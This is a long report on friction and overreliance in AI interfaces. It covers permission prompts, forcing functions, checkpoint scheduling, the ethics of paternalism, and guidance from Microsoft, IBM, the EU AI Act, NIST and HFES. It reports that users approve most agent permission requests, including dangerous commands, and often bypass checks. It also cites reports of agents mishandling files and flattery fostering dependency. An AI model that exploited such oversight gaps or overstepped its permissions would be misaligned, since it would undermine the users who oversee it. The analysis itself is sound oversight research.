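Much of what people ask AI to do can go wrong without serious harm. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify almost a million actions that AI agents took through the company's developer service. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic couldn't see everything its customers' systems did, and some damage is expensive even when someone can undo it. Still, a confirmation step before every action would interrupt many harmless ones.

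The more accurate an AI is, the more effort people waste checking correct answers. If one in 50 outputs is wrong, a person who checks them all checks 49 correct answers for every error they can catch. Each check takes time, and some lead the person to reject a correct answer.

Annoyed users may also leave. Buçinca and colleagues expected products with forcing functions to attract fewer users than products with simple explanations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which favours preserving human oversight, concedes that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh's team point out that too much disruption can make the work itself worse.

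ChatGPT users seem to tolerate little delay. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a router, software that sent harder questions to slower reasoning models, which could take minutes to answer. According to an anonymous source cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, the router reduced ChatGPT's daily users, and OpenAI withdrew it for free users. The slow answers weren't deliberate friction, and they were expensive to produce, so this is only indirect evidence about friction. A person who switches to a faster product also loses whatever protection the friction gave them.

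### A rule for deciding

These costs have to be weighed against the errors that friction prevents. Let:

- e be the AI's error rate
- a be the increase in the share of wrong outputs that people reject
- b be the increase in the share of right outputs that people reject
- L be the loss from accepting an error
- G be the loss from discarding a right answer
- c be the time that the friction takes for each output

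Friction pays when:

e × a × L > (1 − e) × b × G + c

The left side is the loss that friction prevents on an average output. The right side is the value of the good answers people reject because of the friction, plus the time it takes them.

Suppose a is 0.16 and b is 0.05, roughly the changes in the 2021 food experiment. Suppose also that repairing an accepted error takes 100 minutes, discarding a right answer loses 20 minutes, and the friction takes half a minute. The value of b is an estimate, and the three times are invented for illustration.

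| Minutes per output | AI wrong 25% of the time | AI wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented | 4.0 | 0.32 |
| Right answers discarded | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Time spent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Net result | 2.75 saved | 1.16 lost |

With these numbers, the friction breaks even at an error rate of about 9%. At an error rate of 2%, it is worthwhile only if an accepted error does more harm than losing about 460 minutes, or nearly eight hours. A clumsy sentence in an email rarely does that much harm, but a wrong drug dose easily could.

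Two-thirds of the loss in the second column comes from discarded right answers, so a designer may gain more from friction that leads users to reject only wrong answers than from friction that takes less time. The students who had to justify each writing suggestion accepted 24 percentage points fewer flawed ones and no fewer sound ones, and spent about 0.4 extra minutes per decision. If those results held when only 2% of suggestions were flawed, which is doubtful because people would seldom see an error, requiring a justification would save time overall whenever an error wasted more than about 80 minutes.

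The rule also obscures the fact that friction and errors can affect different people. Friction takes the user's time and loses the company customers who get annoyed, but an error the user accepts may harm a patient or client. A product team that listens only to its users will therefore tend to add too little friction when errors would harm someone else.

### How friction wears off

Computer security researchers encountered this problem before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises their findings. Few people read or understand the permission screens that appear when they install an app, and people accept consent dialogs that look like boilerplate out of habit. How well warnings work depends heavily on their design.

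Much the same seems to happen with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask for permission before each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. This is weak evidence of carelessness, since nearly all the actions were probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and one permission request in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

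The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check for risky actions. Even so, most testers approved the dangerous command at every stage, which is hard to explain by fatigue alone.

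The decision rule can be used to estimate how much this decline matters. Suppose a request takes five seconds to read, one command in a thousand is dangerous, and people never refuse a safe one. If they catch 17% of dangerous commands, the requests save time overall when a dangerous command would cause more than about eight hours of lost work. If they catch 5%, the threshold rises to about 28 hours. So a request that people mostly ignore could still be worth having in front of a company's main database, but hardly anywhere else.

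Claude Code users behaved differently when the agent showed them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Many may have rejected a plan because they wanted something else, so the rate doesn't measure how many mistakes they caught, but they clearly weren't approving plans by reflex. A plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, and one decision covers many actions.

Requests to approve single commands are often hard to judge, even for someone who is paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. In 31 of them, the user had approved an action without useful information about its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but the script can contain any code. In 80 reports, the user had switched to automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session.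 The reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because they cover only cases where something went wrong.

People often turn off permission requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research and commercial products, finds that the usual alternative to constant requests is an automatic reviewer that people have little or no control over.

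Designers can easily misread the resulting data. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than increased trust. This is another problem with Google's advice to automate more when trust is high.

Optimists might argue that people will learn to supervise AI, as they learned which search results to believe. Anthropic's usage data gives this some support. As people gained experience with Claude Code, they used full automatic approval more often, in over 40% of sessions compared with about 20% at first, but they also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. Interruptions may also have risen because people who approve each action can say no when the agent asks, while people who have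 turned the requests off can object only by interrupting. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* responds to the optimistic view that search engines return results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions while a long plan is already under way.

### Mandatory checkpoints

If people turn friction off when they can, a designer might make it compulsory. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) presents CoSLR, a tool that does this for researchers writing systematic literature reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question. The tool drafts each stage, but a person has to approve the search strategy, choose which papers to include and validate the final report.

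After about 15 minutes with the tool, 27 of 63 participants (42.9%) rated its usability highly. When asked how far they trusted the generated summaries and reports without further human checking, 22 (34.9%) chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale, 22 were neutral, and 19 chose one of the bottom two.

A third of the participants were worryingly ready to trust a literature review they had barely used, but the study measured attitudes, not behaviour. Islam and colleagues didn't record whether anyone checked a summary against a paper, and they planted no errors for participants to catch. They conclude that the checkpoints didn't make the interface unworkable, but nobody tried a version without them, so the survey can't show how the checkpoints affected usability.

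A single confirmation is enough to pass any of the tool's checkpoints. Islam and colleagues suggest requiring more than that at the stages where an error would do the most damage, such as deciding which studies to include. There, the tool could make the person open a cited source or check particular claims against the evidence. They haven't tested this proposal.

Over longer periods, checking AI output can become a separate job. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Besides teaching and marking, the tutors reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students and wrote feedback on its behaviour. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week.

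The tutors could manage the workload, but they found it repetitive and rarely knew whether their feedback had changed anything. One complained that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". So the burden of a check depends on more than the time it takes. People resent a five-minute check more if they suspect that nobody will use the result, and they are probably less careful too.

In week 9, the researchers added five features to the tutors' interface and used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions. Tutors liked a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for discussing them with one another, but neither feature resolved their doubts about whether the work mattered. They also used some features in unplanned ways. For example, one tutor commented on the AI's mistakes using a tool meant for messaging students.

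The interface didn't cause all of the problems. Tutors disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one noticed that they had judged the same behaviour to be a problem in one chat but not in another. Friction can't help people catch errors if nobody has decided what counts as an error. The study covered eight people in one course, so its findings may not apply elsewhere, and Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the tutors caught. But they make a strong case against requiring a person to approve every output, arguing that someone who approves as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

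### Putting friction where it matters

Buçinca and colleagues proposed using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they would substantially improve the decision. A system would predict those cases from the AI's uncertainty and from how much the person enjoys effortful thinking. This follows from the decision rule, because friction on a few risky outputs has a higher e or L than friction on all outputs. It might also slow habituation, since people would see fewer prompts, but the relevant cases are hard to predict.

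*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt, and it concerns when an agent should stop for a check during a long task. One early mistake can spoil every later step. Suppose an agent fills a shopping cart in eight steps and gets each one right 87.5% of the time. The chance that it makes no mistake is 0.875⁸, or about 34%. If the first step is wrong and the user finds out at the end, the agent has to redo all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds at 20 seconds each. If the user catches the mistake by checking after the third step, the agent has to redo only three steps, which takes 60 seconds.

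Checking after every step would avoid most of this rework but take too much of the user's time. For each possible gap between checks, the model calculates the expected time to confirm the result, find the first error and redo the work, using the chance that the first error falls at each step. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule of checks that takes the least total time.

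Zhou and colleagues tested this schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks reduced the average time per task by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The reduction was about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and almost zero when it made the mistake midway. When the mistake came late, the scheduled checks increased the time by 4.5%. Thirty-nine participants preferred the scheduled checks.

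This is good evidence that friction can save time. When a check prevents enough rework, c in the decision rule is negative. But the agent made a mistake in six of each person's seven tasks, so there were far more errors to catch than there would be with a reliable agent. The schedule also addresses only when people should look, and the model assumes that they recognise an error when they do. In the group's own earlier study with eight people, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 tasks.

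Participants were only partly reliable at judging where they needed checks. They wanted more checks for important tasks, such as planning a trip, and fewer for adding groceries to a cart, although agents often failed at the groceries. They were considering how serious an error would be (L) but neglecting how likely it was (e). Zhou and colleagues suggest making checks compulsory before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. This is sensible because a schedule that minimises time would not account for a rare mistake that deletes someone's files.

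A system can also change what it shows based on its reliability. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. One group of 125 saw inaccurate AI predictions, while the system withheld them from another group of 134. Withholding them recovered part of the accuracy lost to the bad predictions. But it also made clinicians more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated, perhaps because they took the missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. This increase appeared only among clinicians with no previous AI experience. Apple's advice to show nothing when confidence is low carries the same risk, and a message such as "no reliable prediction for this patient" might reduce it.

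Friction can also depend on the user's knowledge. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, gave 100 people multiple-choice questions on four subjects and let them click a button to see a language model's answer. For 53 of them, the program added a second button in subjects where they had outscored the model on a short quiz. A reminder beside it showed how many questions out of ten the model and the person were each expected to get right.

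People asked for the model's answer less often, and their accuracy hardly changed. They also asked less often in biology, where nobody had done well enough on the quiz to see the extra button. The reminder may have lowered their opinion of the model in general, leading them to underrely on it in a subject where they needed its help. The quiz also had only five questions per subject. A person who is right 60% of the time has a one-in-three chance of getting at least four of five, so the program must have misjudged some people. Collins and colleagues describe the result as less overreliance, but they counted clicks and didn't report how often people accepted wrong answers.

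*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests adapting to people's Need for Cognition. This approach is even less certain, because it could widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't.

Another proposal is to vary friction by topic. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), a study of AI advice-giving styles, suggests direct answers for objective facts and slower, more reflective ones for subjective or high-stakes topics. But a question about a drug dose is both factual and high-stakes, so the harm an error could cause is a better guide than the kind of question. The paper's more useful recommendation is that people should understand why a system prompts them to pause, since badly targeted friction frustrates them without making them reflect.

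### Is it paternalistic to make people think?

Someone who wants a quick answer may resent a product that makes them think first. Such friction can be paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with a person's choices for their own good. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on the ethics of AI assistance, treats paternalism as unjustified when someone changes another person's options to what the first person considers best for the second, without meeting the burden of justification. A company can do this by designing a product without understanding its users' goals. For example, a translator who is fluent in both languages and wants a rough draft gains nothing from having to justify each sentence they keep.

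Advocates of friction reply that it makes people freer. The interviewee in Speculative Friction's *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps* argues that slowing down gives people a chance to think for themselves and consider other courses of action. The book chapter *Epistemic Paternalism and Social Media* goes further, claiming that freedom and autonomy require the paternalistic remedies it proposes for algorithms that shape what people read.

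A seamless interface can also steer people. For example, a large "Accept" button beside a small "Review" link pushes them towards accepting, which usually suits the company. But this is a better reason to remove that push than to add one in the other direction. A translator who has already thought about the task doesn't need a compulsory pause.

Some kinds of friction intrude less than others. Requiring a second click leaves the AI's answer available, as Collins and colleagues point out, whereas withholding the answer removes the user's choice to see it. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that AI systems in high-stakes work should treat users as capable of judging claims and let them inspect and contest the output. By this standard, showing a lawyer the source passage for a claim respects the lawyer's judgment more than locking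 the answer for 30 seconds, and it probably catches more errors. Karnatak and colleagues consider their framework less applicable to low-stakes outputs, where the case against adding friction is strongest.

The objection that friction is paternalistic mostly fails when someone other than the user would bear the loss. If a hospital makes doctors record a diagnosis before they see the AI's, the rule is there to protect patients, so the doctors' preference for a faster screen counts for much less. The hospital still has to show that the rule works, because a useless precaution wastes time doctors could spend on patients.

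For private tasks, people could decide for themselves when they want friction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people without a software background write plain-language rules about the consequences an agent is allowed to cause, such as a rule that it must ask before deleting anything. The experiment compares these rules with approving each action and with automatic review, and measures how much overreach each approach blocks and how much of the person's time it takes.

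Rules like these answer the paternalism objection well because users choose their own interruptions. But they offer the least protection to people who trust the AI too much, because those people will see little reason to write any. A designer could give everyone a few default interruptions before irreversible actions and let people remove them in private work. Many would remove them, as Claude Code's users did, and some would regret it.

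## Have later guidelines, standards and laws addressed overreliance?

Most newer guidelines recognise that people can rely on AI too much, and those from Microsoft and IBM recommend adding friction to counter this. European Union (EU) law will require companies to account for automation bias in high-risk AI systems, but not until December 2027 at the earliest. Few of these documents tell designers to measure how often people accept wrong output, so a team could follow them and still not know whether it had reduced overreliance.

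### How Microsoft came to study overreliance

Microsoft's 18 guidelines never mention overreliance. Three years after Microsoft published them, *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022) reviewed about 60 papers on the problem's causes, measurement, consequences and remedies. The review links the new interest to calls from policymakers and practitioners for more human oversight of AI, which makes users "the last line of defense against AI failures". Users can't provide that defence if they accept the failures.

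Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on generative AI for *Appropriate reliance on Generative AI*. They report that three remedies help reduce overreliance: explanations that focus on verification, first-person expressions of uncertainty, and the AI's critiques of its own output. They say these work by making the output easier to verify.

That explanation fits a quotation from a source better than it fits a hedge, because the random hedges in the medical experiment seem to have prompted people to check without making checking any easier.

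Passi and colleagues also saw promise in highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output. But in one later experiment, shading uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. The review did advise teams to test every remedy in their own product, because a remedy can increase overreliance.

In Microsoft's talk *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, the speaker says people are generally not inclined to verify AI output. She calls the most popular remedy a "warning sticker", a notice such as "AI-generated content might be incorrect", and considers it only partly useful. People seem to have learned that AI makes mistakes, but the same notice appears beside right and wrong answers, so it can't help anyone tell them apart.

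### What the 2025 framework asks of a product team

Microsoft turned this research into a procedure in 2025. *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) derived three design goals from what had kept people from relying on AI appropriately in several studies. Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues (2025) built the goals into Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a step-by-step guide for product managers, engineers, designers and user researchers. Two of the framework's four authors, Vorvoreanu and Ruth Kikin-Gil, had worked on the 2019 guidelines.

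The framework defines overreliance as accepting incorrect or incomplete output, "typically because AI system design makes it difficult to spot errors". This puts most of the responsibility on the product instead of the user. Including incomplete output is useful because a contract summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit an important clause. However, the framework covers only products whose output draws on a reliable source, such as a company database or web search results. It excludes chatbots that answer without such a source, although their answers are often harder to check.

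A team first estimates the risk, using questions about three things:

- **Mistakes:** what kinds the AI makes, how often, and how hard they are for users to detect.
- **Impact:** what happens when users accept them, and how this differs between low-stakes and high-stakes tasks.
- **Users:** whether they know little about AI or the subject, are new to the task, or already trust AI highly.

These questions cover most of what a team needs to decide whether the benefits of friction outweigh its drawbacks. Microsoft also points out that rare mistakes may be harder to detect and can still do great harm, so a low error rate isn't enough to rule friction out. To make the risk vivid, teams imagine a news headline about it, such as Microsoft's example, "Company Loses Millions After Relying on Faulty GenAI Product Data."

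The framework recommends finding mistakes through systematic measurement, red teaming (having testers try to make the system fail) and user feedback. User feedback is the weakest of the three methods because users can report only the errors they notice.

The team then works towards the three goals:

| Goal | Example remedies | How Microsoft suggests testing them |
|---|---|---|
| Create realistic mental models | Introductions for new users, disclaimers, tooltips, expressions of uncertainty | Usability testing, heuristic evaluation, other user research |
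| Signal to users when to verify | Expressions of uncertainty, cognitive forcing functions | Cognitive walkthrough, usability testing |
| Facilitate verification | Sources and explanations that are easy to find and use | Usability testing of accuracy, time on task and satisfaction |

For the first goal, Microsoft refers teams to three of its original guidelines: G1 on what a system can do, G2 on how well it can do it, and G11 on why it did what it did. G2 fits this goal best, since users who expect mistakes have a reason to look for them. G11 is riskier. Microsoft now warns in the framework that explanations can increase trust even when they are wrong, and that merely showing sources can make people trust an output more. This warning is more cautious than Li and colleagues' endorsement of G11 two years earlier.

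For the second goal, Microsoft lists forms of friction such as confirmation dialogues, time to think, and having the AI criticise its output or question the user. This brings back the confirmation step that Amershi and colleagues left out in 2019. But a dialogue that appears after every output, right or wrong, doesn't signal *when* to verify. People may also pay little attention to it, as the coding testers who approved dangerous commands show. To meet Microsoft's stated goal, the dialogue would have to appear mainly when an error was likely or would be serious.

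The framework's reference list also includes little evidence for forcing functions. It has research on AI systems that phrase explanations as questions and on models that criticise their own answers, but no experiment on making people wait or decide first, though Microsoft directs readers to its longer reviews. The third goal has better support, including Fok and Weld's work on verifiable explanations.

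### A test that could still miss the problem

Some of Microsoft's recommended methods, such as heuristic evaluation and the cognitive walkthrough, involve no users. In a cognitive walkthrough, specialists go through a task step by step and judge whether a user would know what to do. Either method could show that a source link is hard to find, but not how many people accept a false claim beside it.

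Usability testing involves users, and measuring their accuracy is better than asking how much they trust the product. But none of the listed methods includes an instruction to show users wrong outputs on purpose. Suppose eight people each complete five tasks with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time. Together they will see two errors on average, and there is about a 13% chance that they will see none. With so few errors, the team can't estimate an overreliance rate.

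Accuracy can also improve while overreliance gets worse, as happened when Kim and colleagues added explanations to a chatbot's answers. A team following the framework's table might reasonably keep such explanations and report that it had made verification easier.

Vorvoreanu and colleagues give user researchers tips on assessing overreliance in a separate report, so a team that also reads it will be better prepared. The framework would be stronger if its own table included instructions to plant errors and report how many wrong outputs people accepted and how many right ones they rejected. This would be a small change, since Microsoft describes the framework as unfinished and says user research is essential for finding out whether a remedy works.

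### IBM's advice to use friction

IBM's principles address overreliance more directly. Weisz and colleagues wrote six principles for generative AI, each with four strategies. One, "Design for Appropriate Trust & Reliance", is about helping users decide when to rely on an output and teaching them to be sceptical of it. Its strategies are to explain what the system can and can't do, give rationales for outputs, make the AI's role clear, and "Use friction to avoid overreliance" by slowing people down at important decisions.

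Weisz and colleagues give three examples of friction: offering several AI-generated options, highlighting uncertainty, and making people create something or decide before they see the AI's output. As evidence, they cite only the 2021 food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Deciding first was one of the forcing functions in that experiment, but displaying the AI's uncertainty was among the simpler designs that the forcing functions outperformed, so the experiment does not support treating it as friction.

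IBM's real-world example is Google's chatbot Bard, which displayed several drafts of an answer. Weisz and colleagues suggest that this could encourage people to slow down and compare the drafts. It could, but someone in a hurry can accept the first one, and if every draft repeats the same false claim, a careful reader may become more confident in it.

IBM's strategy on rationales has a similar weakness. It recommends identifying the source material behind an output or showing the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering, but gives designers no reason to prefer one to the other. Sources reduced overreliance in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but reasoning traces did not in Palod and colleagues' test.

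The principle began as "Design for Explanations". After feedback from researchers and IBM designers, Weisz and colleagues decided that explanations were only a means to appropriate reliance. The change was sensible, because a team could have satisfied the original principle by adding an explanation, whether or not it made users' reliance more appropriate.

The team's main evaluation followed Microsoft's 2019 method. Eighteen practitioners, 16 of them user experience designers, inspected nine commercial products, with two people assigned to each product for about an hour. They found 286 examples of the principles in use. Four practitioners rated the principle on trust and reliance "not relevant". All four had inspected image or music generators and felt that overreliance mattered less in creative work. The researchers responded by adding risks that do apply to creative work, such as bias and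 poor quality.

The objection was partly right. A musician who dislikes a generated melody can hear what is wrong with it. But an illustrator may not notice that a generated picture of a historical event is inaccurate, so the risk depends on whether a picture has to be accurate as well as attractive.

In a later round, two IBM design teams used the principles to come up with 102 ideas for their products. This is good evidence that designers can apply the advice, but nobody measured whether people who used the resulting products would catch more errors. IBM also encourages designers to evaluate products by inspecting them against the principles. Participants in a 62-person workshop found ten usability issues and six new feature ideas in an hour. Such inspections are useful, but they can't measure how often users over-rely on a product.

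### Principles for AI agents

*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 principles for AI agents, which can act on a mistake before the user has seen it. The principles cover first use, ongoing interaction, long-term use and recovery from failure. None uses the word "overreliance", but one recommends briefing users on an agent's capabilities and limits to avoid "both over-trust and under-trust", and another warns that warm or humanlike behaviour can create too much trust.

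A third principle is to actively prevent "unhealthy dependency", for example by removing flattery and exaggerated claims about what the agent can do. Such dependency overlaps with overreliance but is not the same. A lonely person may depend on a companion chatbot that never states a falsehood, while an accountant who dislikes an agent and uses it once may accept a wrong figure. Removing exaggerated claims would help both, but clearer limits on the relationship would help only the lonely person.

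Zhu and colleagues' principles include little about friction. They recommend that users always be able to override an agent, and they defend requests for confirmation against the criticism that such requests make agents less capable, but they give no rule for when an agent should ask. They also advise designers to minimise non-urgent interruptions because people tolerate them poorly, which fits the evidence that people stop reading frequent requests. However, designers who follow this advice may leave out early checks on long tasks, which seldom feel urgent even though they can save the most rework.

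The most unusual principle is to put consistency ahead of accuracy. It rests on research by Sylvain Daronnat and colleagues, who found that people can adapt to an agent whose errors are predictable. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors in 100 outputs, all from confusing the day and month in dates. A user who discovers the pattern can catch every error by checking the dates. If the errors were random, the user would have to check everything. But the benefit depends on someone discovering the pattern, and until then consistent errors may look more trustworthy than random ones because they never contradict each other.

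The team's choice of evidence helps to explain why overreliance gets so little attention. They searched one large database for papers with "human-agent" in the title, or both "agent" and "design", and kept 106 of the 216 results. *To Trust or to Think*, the paper on the food experiment, has none of these words in its title. The search also covered only papers from 2019 onward, because the team assumed that Amershi and colleagues had already covered earlier work. Since the 2019 guidelines leave out overreliance, both teams probably missed the older research on the psychology of automation.

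Three evaluators then inspected nine agents, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and Character.ai, for about an hour and a half each. They rated each agent from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed) on every principle that applied. ChatGPT had the highest average, at 1.14. Across the agents, the principle on dependency averaged −1.22. The scores suggest where products neglect the advice, but they come from experts who were looking for violations. Zhu and colleagues say that principles are not enough and propose measuring inappropriate reliance in future benchmarks.

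Overreliance can also disappear when researchers combine many sets of principles. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) draws 44 aspects of good design from 18 papers and sorts them into eight categories, such as transparency, autonomy and safety. None of the categories is about reliance, and trust appears under accountability.

Herrmann takes a socio-technical view, which treats a workplace's people, routines and software as one system. This view offers two ideas that guidelines for a single screen tend to miss. Colleagues can help explain what an AI system does, and workers should be able to choose when in a task to use it, which would let them form their own view first. Herrmann also observes that a person may trust an AI system because a trusted colleague does. If the colleague never checked it either, a whole office can overrely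 on the same tool. He derives these ideas from the literature and doesn't test whether they reduce errors.

### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act is the only binding rule among these documents. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

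- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, which the law describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, and it rightly gives special attention to systems that advise human decision-makers. But people who know about a bias don't necessarily resist it, as the weak evidence for alerting doctors to error-prone situations suggests. A company might try to comply by adding a paragraph on automation bias to its training material, and its overseers could still accept just as many errors. The rights to override and stop a system have the same limit as Microsoft's guideline on easy dismissal,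 since people use them only after noticing that something is wrong.

Other articles partly address this gap. Under Article 13, the instructions must include the system's expected accuracy and the circumstances that could affect it, which is close to a legal version of G2. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the law requires a figure only for the AI's accuracy, not for the accuracy of the decisions people make with it or the share of AI errors they catch.

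A defender of Article 14 could argue that a law covering everything from recruitment software to medical devices can't prescribe a particular interface design, and that technical standards should supply the detail. A regulator could also reasonably decide that oversight isn't "effective" unless overseers catch a fair share of errors. Both points are sound, but they leave the hardest question to future standards and regulators' decisions.

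Article 14 does require one strict form of friction. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Suppose each performs like Person B in the earlier example, who accepted 40% of wrong outputs and rejected 7.5% of right ones. If their judgments were independent, both would accept only 16% of false matches, but at least one would reject about 14% of true ones. In practice the protection would be weaker, because people are likely to be fooled by the same faces. The requirement also doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

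None of this applies yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act, postponing Article 14 without changing its wording. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The original date for the first group was 2 August 2026. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late.

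Many older systems will be exempt for longer. A high-risk system that is on the market before its compliance date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recruitment tool that a private company starts using in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

The amendments also weakened a duty that applies beyond high-risk systems. The AI Act had required every company that develops or uses AI to ensure that its staff understood the technology well enough. Companies now have to take measures to help staff gain that understanding. The European Parliament and Council justify the change by citing the burden on smaller businesses. Training is a modest defence against overreliance, but it was the law's most relevant defence for office workers using ordinary chatbots, which Article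 14 normally doesn't cover.

### Testing people when the AI fails

In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a generative AI profile as part of its voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. The profile lists automation bias and over-reliance among the problems that can arise from how people and AI work together, but it does not require companies to change their interfaces or show that their users catch errors.

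The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body with more than 3,000 members, goes furthest on testing. Its policy statement, *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, draws on about 40 years of research into automation. The statement doesn't use the word "overreliance", but it says people must know when to reject an AI's output. It says this is difficult because people tend to anchor on the AI's recommendation and then look for information that agrees or disagrees with it, instead of judging the case independently.

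For safety-critical uses such as driving, flying and healthcare, HFES recommends testing AI systems in realistic conditions with representative users. The tests must show that people can detect the AI's failures and take over in time to avoid an accident, even when they are distracted or have stopped paying close attention. This would correct the main weakness of the Microsoft and IBM evaluations, because such tests have to include AI failures.

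HFES also says that people using the AI should be at least as safe as people working without it, whether or not the AI is reliable. The food experiment wasn't safety-critical, but it shows how hard that standard would be to meet. On questions the AI got wrong, people with forcing functions still did much worse than people without AI.

They would have failed it even though people who used the AI with them were more accurate overall than people without AI. If the task were diagnosing cancer, a strict reading of the HFES standard could keep hospitals from using a tool that saved more patients than it harmed. The standard makes more sense for a car or an aircraft, where a single failure can kill people who would have been safe without the automation. For medical advice, it would be better to report both results and weigh them openly.

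The rest of the statement resembles other guidelines. HFES recommends that AI systems explain each recommendation and display their confidence and the reliability of their data while people use them. It cites studies in which such measures helped, but explanations and confidence displays have had mixed effects in the experiments on overreliance. It also recommends timely alerts when a person needs to step in, but these can't help with an error the system doesn't detect. Despite its concern about anchoring, HFES doesn't recommend that people make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice.

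HFES would also make developers liable for how their systems perform, arguing that it is wrong to blame users who can't know when a system is failing. Liability would give companies a financial reason to reduce overreliance, which they often lack when a mistake harms someone other than their customer. It would work best for accidents, because a wrong summary that nobody checks won't lead to a claim.

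### The newer advice beside the experiments

The table below compares each document's advice with the experimental evidence. It omits Microsoft's 2022 review and 2025 lessons report, which provide the background to the framework.

| Document | Does it name overreliance? | Main advice for an interface | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passi and colleagues, 2024 review | Yes | Express doubt in the first person; explain in ways people can verify | Hedges reduced overreliance where people could search the web; explanations helped when checking them was easy |
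| Microsoft, 2025 framework | Yes | Set expectations, signal when to verify, make verification easier | Easier verification has the best support; forcing functions often caught errors at the cost of right answers |
| Weisz and colleagues, IBM principles | Yes | Slow people down at key decisions; show sources or reasoning | Deciding first helped in one experiment but not in others; sources did better than reasoning traces |
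| Zhu and colleagues, agent principles | As over-trust and dependency | Explain limits, allow overrides, interrupt sparingly | Frequent requests lose people's attention, but well-timed checks can save work |
| Herrmann, socio-technical heuristics | Not as a category | Let people choose when to use AI | Advice on demand was one of the forcing functions that reduced overreliance on food choices |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, as automation bias | Make overseers aware of the bias and able to override or stop the system | People can override only the errors they notice |
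| NIST, generative AI profile | Yes | No binding requirement | The effect depends on which measures an organisation chooses |
| HFES, policy statement | Not by that word | Explain outputs, show reliability, and test whether people detect failures | Explanations and confidence displays have mixed effects; tests with AI failures can reveal overreliance |
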